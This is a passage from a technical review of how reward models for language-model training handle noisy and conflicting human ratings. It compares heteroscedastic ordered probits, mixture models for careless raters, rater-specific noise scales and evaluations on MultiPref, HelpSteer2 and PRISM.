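Much larger reversals also occur. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. It reports 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

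Ghafouri and colleagues interpret 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion on the matter. These include all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk, because the researchers could think of no reason to prefer one score over another. They interpret another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, the Kanye West answer can seem balanced one day and evasive another.

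The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader estimates also vary. In the main analysis, 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the figure was 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs. They matched prompts, not responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have had good reason to change the score.

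Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, 17 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. The share was 22 per cent for two questions about reverse-engineering software and 5 per cent for two about Goldman Sachs executives. But the Goldman Sachs questions had an average harm score of about 6, compared with about 49 for the software questions, and scores near the bottom of the scale have little room for a large difference.

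Inconsistent raters might also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than symmetric noise around a common mean. But they measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, adjusted for the rater's overall use of the scale. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent, while one who scores everything close to 100 looks consistent, so part of the apparent bias may come from the measure.

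Raters may sometimes reverse a rating without changing their opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models a rater who finds several options acceptable but has to choose one. Someone who considers both 3 and 4 reasonable may choose 3 one time and 4 the next. Asking raters to mark every grade they would accept could reveal this, whereas repeating the usual question would make them look undecided.

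### Data that could separate the sources

A simple model shows what data researchers would need. Write rater a's latent judgement of output i on one occasion as

U = μᵢ + bₐ + gᵢₐ + eᵢₐ.

Here bₐ is the rater's general leniency, gᵢₐ is the rater's stable taste for this output and eᵢₐ is variation from one occasion to the next. If these are independent, the noise scale in a heteroscedastic model with common thresholds combines all three:

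σᵢ² = Var(b) + Var(gᵢ) + Var(eᵢ).

The average squared difference between two raters' latent judgements of one output is 2σᵢ². For two judgements by the same rater, it is only 2Var(eᵢ), because the rater's leniency and taste cancel out. Comparing the two shows how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency. Differences between grades also depend on the ends of the scale, so in practice an ordered probit has to estimate these variances from the grades.

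| Data | What they can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters per output | Spread on each output | Leniency, taste and inconsistency |
| Also many outputs per rater | Each rater's leniency and thresholds | Taste and inconsistency |
| Also repeated ratings by the same rater | Taste from inconsistency | Different tastes and different readings of the question |

In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, several raters judge each pair and each rater judges many pairs, but no rater judges the same pair twice. The datasets can therefore help estimate raters' thresholds, but they cannot show whether raters disagree about a pair because they hold firm, opposing opinions or because each of them is undecided. This distinction affects what a developer should do about a high σ, because adding raters would average out random choices between replies to a greeting but would not resolve a lasting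 dispute about whether to refuse a request.

Repeated ratings also don't reveal when raters interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste, although clearer instructions might remove it. Detecting this requires interviewing raters or testing statistically whether groups interpret the same questions differently.

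Exam researchers already plan their data this way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses estimates of the variance from different sources to predict how reliable essay scores would be with other numbers of raters and writing tasks. With two human raters and two tasks, the predicted reliability is 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one human rater, students would need to complete at least four tasks of each type to reach the study's target reliability.

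Reward-model developers could do the same with a small part of their budget. If 20 people each rated the same 200 responses twice, several days apart, the study would need 8,000 ratings, about a fifth as many as MultiPref contains. In the earlier example, using 20 raters would reduce the standard error of a response's grade variance from 0.65 to about 0.29, and the second round would show how much of that variance comes from individual raters changing their minds.

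## Tests on held-out human preferences

Held-out tests compare a reward model's predictions with ratings of responses that it did not see in training. The usual measure is accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher reward to the response that raters preferred. Researchers have also tested calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices) and whether a model can identify pairs on which raters disagree. A varying noise scale should help most with these last two measures, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards.

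### Standard reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested each on 500 held-out pairs. They trained for up to ten passes through the data, checked performance every quarter of a pass, and kept the best checkpoint. This gave all their models some protection against overfitting, apart from any that came from modelling noise.

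On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response with the higher reward an average 79 per cent chance of winning when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 66 per cent when most raters had called a tie. These averages cannot fall below 50 per cent, because they always refer to the response with the higher reward. Training on every rater's label made the model less confident about ties, lowering that average to 58 per cent, but it also lowered the average for pairs on which raters agreed to 67 per cent.

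For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a regression model to predict each response's grade from 1 to 5 by minimising squared error. When the model was trained on merged labels, its predicted grades for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 where annotators agreed on a preference, 0.86 for ties and 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The average gap for these strong disagreements was 85 per cent of the gap for agreed preferences.

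These averages don't prove that the gaps are wrong. If three raters strongly prefer A and a fourth strongly prefers B, a 75 per cent chance for A is correct. A stricter check would compare the predicted probability with the vote on each pair.

### A noise scale learned from graded comparisons

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues propose their heteroscedastic model with fixed thresholds, which they train on the share of raters who chose each grade. The table compares it with their other models:

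| Model | Training labels | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Majority preference | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | Every rater's preference | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression | Merged grades | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression | Every rater's grades | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
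| Mean and noise scale | Every rater's preference, without strength or ties | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and noise scale | Every rater's graded comparison | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-grade classifier | Every rater's grades | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

AUROC measures how well a model distinguishes contested pairs from uncontested ones. It is the probability that the model gives a random contested pair a higher disagreement score than a random uncontested pair, so 0.5 is chance.

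The heteroscedastic model is only as accurate as Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels. Its lead of 0.1 points on MultiPref is about two of the 2,000 test ratings. Against Bradley-Terry trained on every rater's preference, it leads by 1.6 points on MultiPref and 0.6 on HelpSteer2, which could plausibly be chance with 500 pairs. Large leads are also hard to get on this measure, because Zhang and colleagues count every rater's label separately. If raters split three to one, even a perfect model scores 75 per cent on that pair.

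The version without strengths or ties follows an earlier method by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, and does far worse. Binary votes cannot identify the noise scale, but this doesn't explain the poor accuracy, because a model that learned the same σ for every response would be an ordinary probit, which should do about as well as Bradley-Terry. The training probably went badly, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the grades helped. On HelpSteer2, the version without grades recognised contested pairs almost as well as the one with them (0.573 against 0.582). The version with grades did considerably better only on MultiPref (0.615 against 0.549).

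During training, Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to the predicted probability of each of the five grades and rescale the total to 1, so no grade has a probability below 4 per cent. This also limits the effect of outlying ratings. In the earlier worked case, a grade of 1 with a probability of 1.1 per cent pulled the mean down with a gradient of 2.64. The added 0.05 reduces this gradient to 0.47, even if σ stays the same. A model with constant noise could use the same safeguard.

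### How well the noise scale identifies contested pairs

For models with a single reward, Zhang and colleagues treat a small gap as the sign of a contested pair. For the heteroscedastic model, they use

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where a low value indicates disagreement and λ is a weight tuned on 500 development pairs.

Every single-reward model scored slightly below 0.5, so contested pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than the other pairs. Those other pairs probably include many ties, since the regression model gave contested pairs smaller gaps on average than agreed preferences.

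A score below 0.5 still contains some information, because a developer could reverse the rule and treat large gaps as a sign of disagreement. The best single-reward models would then score 0.562 on MultiPref and 0.519 on HelpSteer2. The heteroscedastic model would beat them by 0.05 on MultiPref and 0.06 on HelpSteer2, compared with its margins of 0.16 and 0.10 over Bradley-Terry with majority labels.

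The scores are also imprecise. If the test sets contain the same share of strongly contested pairs as the full datasets, the MultiPref test set has about 55 such pairs and the HelpSteer2 test set about 75. The standard error of each AUROC is then roughly 0.04, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.70 for the MultiPref result of 0.615.

With an AUROC of 0.615, the disagreement score is a weak filter. If a developer flagged the tenth of MultiPref pairs with the highest disagreement scores, about 20 per cent of them would have strong preferences on both sides, compared with 11 per cent of all pairs. This estimate assumes that the scores of contested and other pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread. The score could help a developer choose pairs for extra ratings, but it would be a poor basis for deleting data.

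Better detection of pairs with strong preferences on both sides doesn't show that the noise varies, either. In the earlier simulated mixture, where all pairs had the same noise, flagging pairs with small true reward gaps would detect such pairs with an AUROC of about 0.70. Small Bradley-Terry gaps did not identify them in real data, which could mean that noise varies between real pairs or that the models had learned the gaps badly.

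### A separate probability for each grade

The five-grade classifier predicts how many raters will give a response each grade from 1 to 5, without assuming a latent normal curve. It ranks responses by their expected grade. To find contested outputs, Zhang and colleagues look for responses likely to get both 1s and 5s.

The classifier's AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2 is the highest in the table, although its accuracy is 2.5 points below the heteroscedastic model's. One explanation for the higher AUROC is that a single normal distribution cannot describe raters who form separate camps. But the classifier also learns from each response's grades, while the heteroscedastic model learns only from graded differences, and the two use different rules for detecting disagreement. A wide normal distribution can also produce many 1s and 5s, so the researchers would need to fit an ordered probit to the same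 grades and apply the same rule before attributing the difference to the normal distribution. The standard errors are about 0.04, so the 0.066 difference in AUROC may also be partly due to chance.

The classifier found plausible disputes in unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues ran it on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and averaged its predictions over responses from five language models. They read the 50 prompts with the highest scores. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another 8 prompts were underspecified. Disputes over compliance cause only about 4 per cent of the contested pairs in HelpSteer2, so the classifier seems strongly biased towards them. Its rule may work better for refusals, which some people grade 1 and others 5, than for milder differences over length or format. The researchers did not report the same count for prompts with low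 scores, so the benefit over random selection is unknown.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also gives each grade its own probability. Fang and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to theirs, because it too adds coarse quality labels to preference data. A comparison with it could have tested whether their normal curve helps or hurts, but they did not include it among their baselines.

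### A noise scale learned from vote shares

Fang and colleagues begin with a Gaussian reward model that learns a mean and a variance from binary preferences. They train it on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The raters in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, not people. The labels are the shares of votes for each response, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Fang and colleagues discard pairs with an evenly split vote, so the models never train on some of the most contested pairs.

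They tested the models on two other benchmarks. RewardBench covers areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, and designates one response in each pair as the better one. PPE-P consists of human preferences, which makes it more relevant to disagreement. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The columns for anchors average three versions, which differ in the automatic judge that supplied the anchor labels:

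| Size and training data | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | RewardBench, Gaussian | RewardBench, Gaussian with anchors | PPE-P, Bradley-Terry | PPE-P, Gaussian | PPE-P, Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 60.4% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 73.7% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
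| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.2% | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| Average | 69.5% | 69.9% | 74.5% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.9% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model, which models the variance, beats Bradley-Terry in some rows and loses in others, and their average accuracy on human preferences is the same. Fang and colleagues report that Evan Frick, lead author of PPE-P, also found in his 2025 thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, that the two kinds of reward model performed comparably. Comparable performance is what the identification results would predict.

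When trained differently, the same kind of model as the binary mean-variance baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. This supports the suspicion that the baseline's low accuracy came from poor training rather than from the model itself.

### Anchors from automatic judges

The two anchors that make the noise scale identifiable in theory raise accuracy by about 5 points on RewardBench but only half a point on the human preferences in PPE-P, where the improvement is not consistent. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7 per cent under Bradley-Terry to 80.4 per cent, but PPE-P accuracy fell from 59.3 to 58.2 per cent.

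The gains may have little to do with modelling variance. An anchor label records whether an automatic judge put the response in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter. That is new information about quality, which the Bradley-Terry and plain Gaussian models never receive. Fang and colleagues report how accurate the judges are by themselves, which can be set beside the gains over Bradley-Terry in the six settings of the table:

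| Judge | Judge's own accuracy, RewardBench | Average gain from its anchors | Judge's own accuracy, PPE-P | Average gain from its anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 93.1% | 6.5 points | 66.5% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 3.9 points | 59.3% | 0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 4.5 points | 57.6% | 0.4 points |

On each benchmark, the most accurate judge also brings the largest gain, as one would expect if the reward models were learning the judges' opinions. The two DeepSeek judges predict human preferences about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and their anchors barely help on PPE-P. Their grading criteria, which include factual correctness and safety, also overlap with RewardBench, which tests reasoning and safety.

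The reward models do more than reproduce the judges' grades. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors, the largest model trained on HelpSteer2 reaches 61.3 per cent on PPE-P, 3.7 points above the judge and 0.9 above Bradley-Terry. But a reward model that combines human votes with a judge's grades could outperform both sources even if it assumed constant noise.

Giving the same votes and anchors to a model with one σ for all responses would settle the matter by showing how much of the gain remains. Fang and colleagues list no such baseline. They found that half the anchors were enough to beat nearly all the baselines on RewardBench, but this result is consistent with either explanation.

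They also report that the Gaussian model's predicted mean and noise scale are strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them. This suggests that the anchors separate the two quantities, but not that the resulting σ measures human disagreement. The anchored model recovered the true noise scales in a simulation, but the simulated anchors came from the same latent judgements as the votes. The real DeepSeek anchors come from a single score per response, with the judge's random variation turned off.

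We may not learn much about human disagreement from automatic judges. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare MultiPref responses, it picked a winner in 74 per cent of contested pairs, 73 per cent of pairs where raters agreed on a preference, and 43 per cent of ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57 per cent of contested pairs and 65 per cent of agreed ones, but the difference disappeared when raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

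### Calibration

Log loss can reveal overconfidence that accuracy misses. A model that gives every pair a 50 per cent chance has a log loss of 0.693. RewardBench is less useful here, since each pair has one designated answer and a model can lower its loss by becoming more confident about easy pairs. On PPE-P, the results that Fang and colleagues report for the same six settings average as follows:

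| Model | Average log loss on PPE-P | Settings with a loss below 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.897 | 2 of 6 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 0.735 | 2 of 6 |
| Gaussian, soft labels | 0.760 | 2 of 6 |
| Gaussian with anchors, average of three judges | 0.693 | 4 of 6 |

The largest improvement comes from replacing majority labels with soft labels, as the theory of contested votes suggests. With the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, this change lowered the loss from 0.911 to 0.663 but raised accuracy by only half a point. On HelpSteer2, however, the same model had a lower loss with majority labels (0.669) than with soft labels (0.732).

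Adding a variance without anchors made calibration slightly worse on average. The anchored models did better, but their average loss is no lower than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 50 per cent. Much of their advantage could again come from scale, since dividing all of a Bradley-Terry model's reward gaps by a suitable number would bring its loss to 0.693 or below. A fair test of input-dependent noise would first rescale each competing model's gaps by a single number fitted on separate data.

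### Learned thresholds with constant noise

Afsharrad and colleagues tested an ordered logit with symmetric thresholds that uses graded preferences and assumes constant noise. They trained for eight passes on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with one seven-level grade per pair. Averaged over three language models and both datasets, the ordered logit scored 78.5 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 76.8 per cent for the best hand-set adjustment to Bradley-Terry. On RM-Bench, it scored 63.8 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent. They describe the typical advantage as 2 to 5 per cent, but it is smaller against the best alternative.

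The improvement over plain Bradley-Terry was larger in the one case reported. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the ordinal model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly and Bradley-Terry 433. Part of the difference may come from the long training, since plain Bradley-Terry has no penalty to stop reward gaps growing over eight passes. Still, the ordinal model made 35 per cent fewer errors with constant noise, so a gain over Bradley-Terry is not by itself evidence for a varying σ.

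The ordinal model also predicts how strong a preference is. Afsharrad and colleagues report that on validation data it predicted the exact grade for about 55 per cent of pairs and came within one grade for about 85 per cent. On the test pairs, it predicted the exact grade for 30 per cent, came within one grade for 72.5 per cent and within two for 93 per cent. The test figures are more reliable, because researchers often use validation data to choose a model's settings.

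The comparison with thresholds fitted after training probably overstates the ordinal model's advantage. The three models with thresholds fitted this way predicted the exact grade 11, 13 and 16 per cent of the time, while picking one of the seven grades at random would be right about 14 per cent of the time. Their frozen reward gaps may be too large for the fixed logistic noise, and moving the thresholds cannot fully correct that. Fitting one constant noise scale along with the thresholds would make the comparison with joint training fairer.

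These tests cannot show how the model treats pairs that raters disagree on, because each pair has a single grade. A prediction within one grade is also weak evidence that the predicted spread is right, since a model could centre its distribution correctly on every pair and still be wrong about how many raters disagree.

### Constant and varying noise on the same grades

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting the noise scale σ depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues vary σ but have no constant-noise model trained on the same graded comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues have the constant-noise model but don't vary σ. Fang and colleagues vary σ but also add information from outside judges.

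The missing experiment would train two ordered probits on every rater's grades in MultiPref. Both would have the same language model, learned thresholds and stopping rule, but only one would predict σ from the input. Researchers would compare their log loss on the individual grades of held-out pairs, separately for contested and agreed pairs. Adding a five-grade classifier for the comparisons would show whether the normal curve and shared thresholds are too restrictive.

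A comparison of log loss on held-out ratings could be quite sensitive to variation in noise. Suppose all pairs have a reward gap of 1, half have a noise scale of 0.5 and half have a noise scale of 2, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5. A model given the correct noise scale for each pair has an average log loss about 0.23 lower than the best model with constant noise, even if the constant-noise model can use a different gap for each kind of pair. If the noise scales are 0.8 and 1.25, the advantage is only about 0.03, but 500 test pairs with four raters each would probably still be enough to detect it. A real model has to predict the noise scale from the text and would capture only part of this advantage, so a null result could mean either that the noise hardly varies or that the model cannot predict where it does.

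## When the noise does not depend on the input

If the noise scale σ is the same for every input, a reward model gains nothing by predicting it. A constant σ only changes the units of the rewards and thresholds, which is why it is conventionally set to 1. The model is then the homoscedastic one and ranks responses in the same order. For the same reason, Stata's *hetoprobit*, the manual page for a command that fits the heteroscedastic ordered probit, allows no constant term in the equation for log σ. A constant σ can be estimated only if the developer fixes the thresholds in advance, as Zhang and colleagues do, and even then the model needs only one number for it.

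Constant noise still makes learning slower. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90 to 75 per cent. In its gridworld, a method that learns from such labels coped with 10 per cent more noise but did worse when the noise doubled.

### The cost of an unnecessary variance output

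Estimating a constant σ can make the rewards less precise. Suppose a developer knows that the thresholds are ±0.5 and ±1.5 and has many ratings of one response, with a true σ of 1. If the response's true mean is 0, estimating σ as well doesn't make the estimate of the mean less precise, because an error in σ widens or narrows the distribution without shifting it. If the true mean is 2, most grades are 5s, and a higher mean with more noise produces much the same grades as a lower mean with less noise. The developer then needs about 1.9 times as many ratings to estimate the mean as precisely as if σ were known.

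A reward model spreads this increase in loss over many inputs. By a standard approximation, each unnecessary parameter raises the held-out log loss by 1/(2n) per rating, where n is the number of training ratings. A variance output with 4,096 weights, trained on the roughly 40,000 ratings in MultiPref, would add about 0.05. In the earlier example with true noise scales of 0.8 and 1.25, knowing the right scale for each pair lowered the loss by only 0.03. Penalties and early stopping limit the increase, but they also make real variation in noise harder to learn.

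### Testing for constant variance

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether letting σ vary improves the fit by more than chance would. The developer first fits an ordered probit with constant σ, which has log-likelihood ℓ₀, and then fits a second model in which log σ depends on chosen variables, which has log-likelihood ℓ₁. If σ is constant and the sample is large, the statistic 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each variable in the equation for log σ.

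Stata illustrates the test with 2,009 Americans who rated their own health on a five-point scale. Letting the noise depend on age and recent exercise raised the log-likelihood from −2,716.97 to −2,708.55, giving a test statistic of 16.84 with two degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value that large in about 2 of 10,000 samples. The estimated σ rose from 1.01 at age 15 to 1.36 at age 85. But the log-likelihood improved by only 0.004 per person, so the test can detect differences in noise that barely improve prediction.

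The test is much less reliable for a large reward model. With 4,096 weights in the variance output, the statistic would average 4,096 under constant noise, and the 5 per cent cutoff would be about 4,246, compared with 3.84 for a single variable. Those figures assume that training reaches the maximum likelihood, but developers usually stop early. If training the variance output also changes the language model's shared layers, nobody knows how many parameters to count.

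If each response has few ratings and its own σ, the chi-squared approximation fails however large the dataset becomes, because every new response adds a parameter. Predicting σ from features avoids this, but with only one rating per response, the test cannot distinguish noisy raters from a badly predicted mean. Ratings by the same person are also correlated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

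A developer could instead freeze the language model's features and simulate new grades from the fitted constant-noise model, keeping the same responses and raters. Fitting both models to many such datasets would show how much the input-dependent noise model improves the fit by chance. The test would still reject constant variance if the thresholds varied with the input or some raters answered carelessly.

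### Careless answers

Carelessness can look like input-dependent noise even when it affects every response equally. For example, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, an ordered probit gives a very good response (mean 2.5, noise scale 1) a probability of about 0.00003 of getting the lowest grade, so a single rating of 1 has a loss of 10.4. If 10 per cent of ratings are uniformly random, the true probability is about 0.02, which gives a loss of 3.9.

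With many such ratings, an ordered probit with σ fixed at 1 lowers the response's mean from 2.5 to 2.1 to account for the bad grades. If σ can vary, the best fit has a σ of about 2.0 and a mean of 3.1. For a response with a mean of 0, the same share of random answers raises the fitted σ only to 1.06, because low grades are common there anyway. Fitting a heteroscedastic model would therefore suggest that people disagree most about the best and worst responses, even though the raters were equally careless with all of them.

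A mixture model handles this case better. If a share w of ratings is random, the probability of each of the five grades is

(1 − w) × the ordered probit probability + w/5.

In the example, with w at 10 per cent, the mixture gives a probability of about 0.14 per cent that a rater who gave a grade of 1 was answering carefully. Multiplying the grade's downward pull on the mean by this probability reduces it from 4.23 to 0.006, so the grade hardly moves the mean or the noise scale.

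In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer when people compared short video clips, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the choice of 10 per cent, and learns the figure from data instead. The safeguard that Zhang and colleagues added to their grade probabilities is the same mixture with w at 20 per cent, so their heteroscedastic model already had some protection against careless answers.

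Without such a component, ordinal models remain sensitive to stray grades. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, prove that under maximum likelihood the influence of an extreme outlier never falls to zero, whichever standard noise distribution the model uses. They replace the likelihood with measures of fit that, roughly speaking, give less weight to ratings that are improbable under the model.

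Both remedies risk discarding sincere minority opinions. The mixture limits this risk only if w is the same for every input. With w at 10 per cent, random answers explain only 2 per cent of ratings at each grade, so if 30 per cent of raters give a popular answer a 1, the model still has to treat most of those ratings as sincere.

Careless answers may not be uniform, either. *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) lets uncertain answers cluster in the middle or at the ends of the scale. Without this, a rater who clicks the middle rating to save time would make a good response look mediocre, and a uniform component would only partly correct for it.

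### Careful and careless raters

Following the same rater across many inputs can help separate carelessness from real disagreement. In the survey simulations of *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026), some respondents chose every answer at random. Once they made up a fifth of the sample, a mixture model that used each respondent's individual answers had smaller errors than methods that used only total scores.

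Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose a simple model of such raters for binary comparisons. A rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a share p of careful answers favours response A, the rater chooses A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

The value of η can vary between raters but not between inputs for the same rater. Carelessness doesn't change which response is more likely to win, but it distorts the reward gaps. With η at 0.8, if careful raters would prefer A 99 per cent of the time, the expected rate falls to 89 per cent, and the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks by 54 per cent, from 4.60 to 2.11. If they would prefer A 60 per cent of the time, the expected rate falls to 58 per cent, and the gap shrinks by only 20 per cent. A larger constant σ would shrink both gaps by the same proportion.

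Companies often check raters against an expert, but agreement with the expert reveals little about η when the pairs are close. If a fully careful rater and the expert each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, they agree 52 per cent of the time, while a coin-flipper agrees with the expert 50 per cent of the time. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to keep its errors reasonably low.

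They suggest showing raters some pairs twice instead. The chance of giving the same answer both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the chance that a careful rater has to guess anyway. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats the answer 95 per cent of the time, and one with η at 0.8 repeats it 86 per cent of the time. The test doesn't require raters to agree with anyone else, so it does not penalise unusual tastes.

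But we can estimate only the product η(1 − δ) from repeated answers. In the earlier experiment, where people judged pairs again after three days, they made the same choice 68 per cent of the time, which makes the product 0.36. They may have been careless on 64 per cent of the comparisons, or careful throughout but often undecided. A lazy rater who always picks the longer response would also pass the test, because their answers would never change.

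### Raters with different noise scales

Raters can also be consistently more or less precise without answering at random. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap Δ by a scale κ that depends on the rater's characteristics z:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(z)Δ)).

A higher κ means less noise, so κ acts like 1/σ. If Δ is 1, a rater with a κ of 2 chooses A 88 per cent of the time, and a rater with a κ of 0.5 chooses it 62 per cent of the time. A rater with a negative κ tends to choose the worse response. A rater with a low but positive κ makes mistakes mainly on close pairs, while one who answers at random also makes them on obvious pairs.

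Doubling every κ and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix the weight of one part of κ in advance. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a further ambiguity in models that allow negative scales, where reversing the sign of every scale and every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged. To resolve this, a developer needs an assumption, such as that most raters are not adversarial.

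Estimating the rewards is straightforward if κ is known, and vice versa, but estimating both together is harder because the joint loss may have several local minima. Liu, Lu and Sun alternate between small updates to each. They prove that this method converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them, with a squared error that falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Estimating κ generally widens the confidence intervals for the rewards, much as an unnecessary variance output does.

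They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and let κ depend on traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Compared with the baseline group, κ was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.16 higher for those in the United States. Fluent English added only 0.01. The confidence intervals for all of these effects exclude zero.

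Liu, Lu and Sun interpret κ as rationality or expertise, but it may partly measure how well a group's tastes match the shared reward. Someone who carefully prefers short answers would get a low κ if most raters prefer long ones. The intervals are suspiciously narrow, at 0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest of these groups. The analysis treats comparisons as independent, even though each rater supplied about 28 on average, many of them between responses to the same prompt. The main experiments don't test whether varying κ predicts held-out choices better than a constant scale.

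Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, finds that such traits explain little about how people in PRISM use the scale. His method leaves the reward model unchanged and converts its reward r into a predicted score for each rater j:

score = αⱼr + βⱼ.

The slope αⱼ measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to quality, and the offset βⱼ measures the rater's leniency. Six traits, including age, education and English fluency, explained almost none of the variation in either. Only the effect of gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in offsets.

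Fitting a separate slope and offset to each rater's scores, instead of using a single line for everyone, reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.7 points on the 100-point scale. Pulling each rater's line towards the average, more strongly for raters with few or erratic scores, reduced it to 23.3. Much of this improvement came from the offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two responses. The personal adjustments don't change the order of the responses as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 68.3 per cent with or without them. The average log loss on those pairs fell by 5.7 per cent, but the median barely changed, so a minority of the comparisons account for the gain.

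### Training on corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much input-independent noise a constant-noise model can withstand. They trained their symmetric ordered logit on HelpSteer2 after corrupting different shares of the training labels. One type of corruption moves a label one grade up or down with equal probability, staying within the scale. The other replaces it with a random grade.

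| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, one-grade shifts | RewardBench, random labels | RM-Bench, one-grade shifts | RM-Bench, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one grade did almost no harm. This is partly to be expected, because a one-grade shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic and say that the learned thresholds absorb the bias. But the shifts go up and down equally often, so they are symmetric noise. A real bias would move all labels the same way, for instance if raters favoured whichever response they saw first. The thresholds could not absorb such a bias because they must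 be symmetric around zero.

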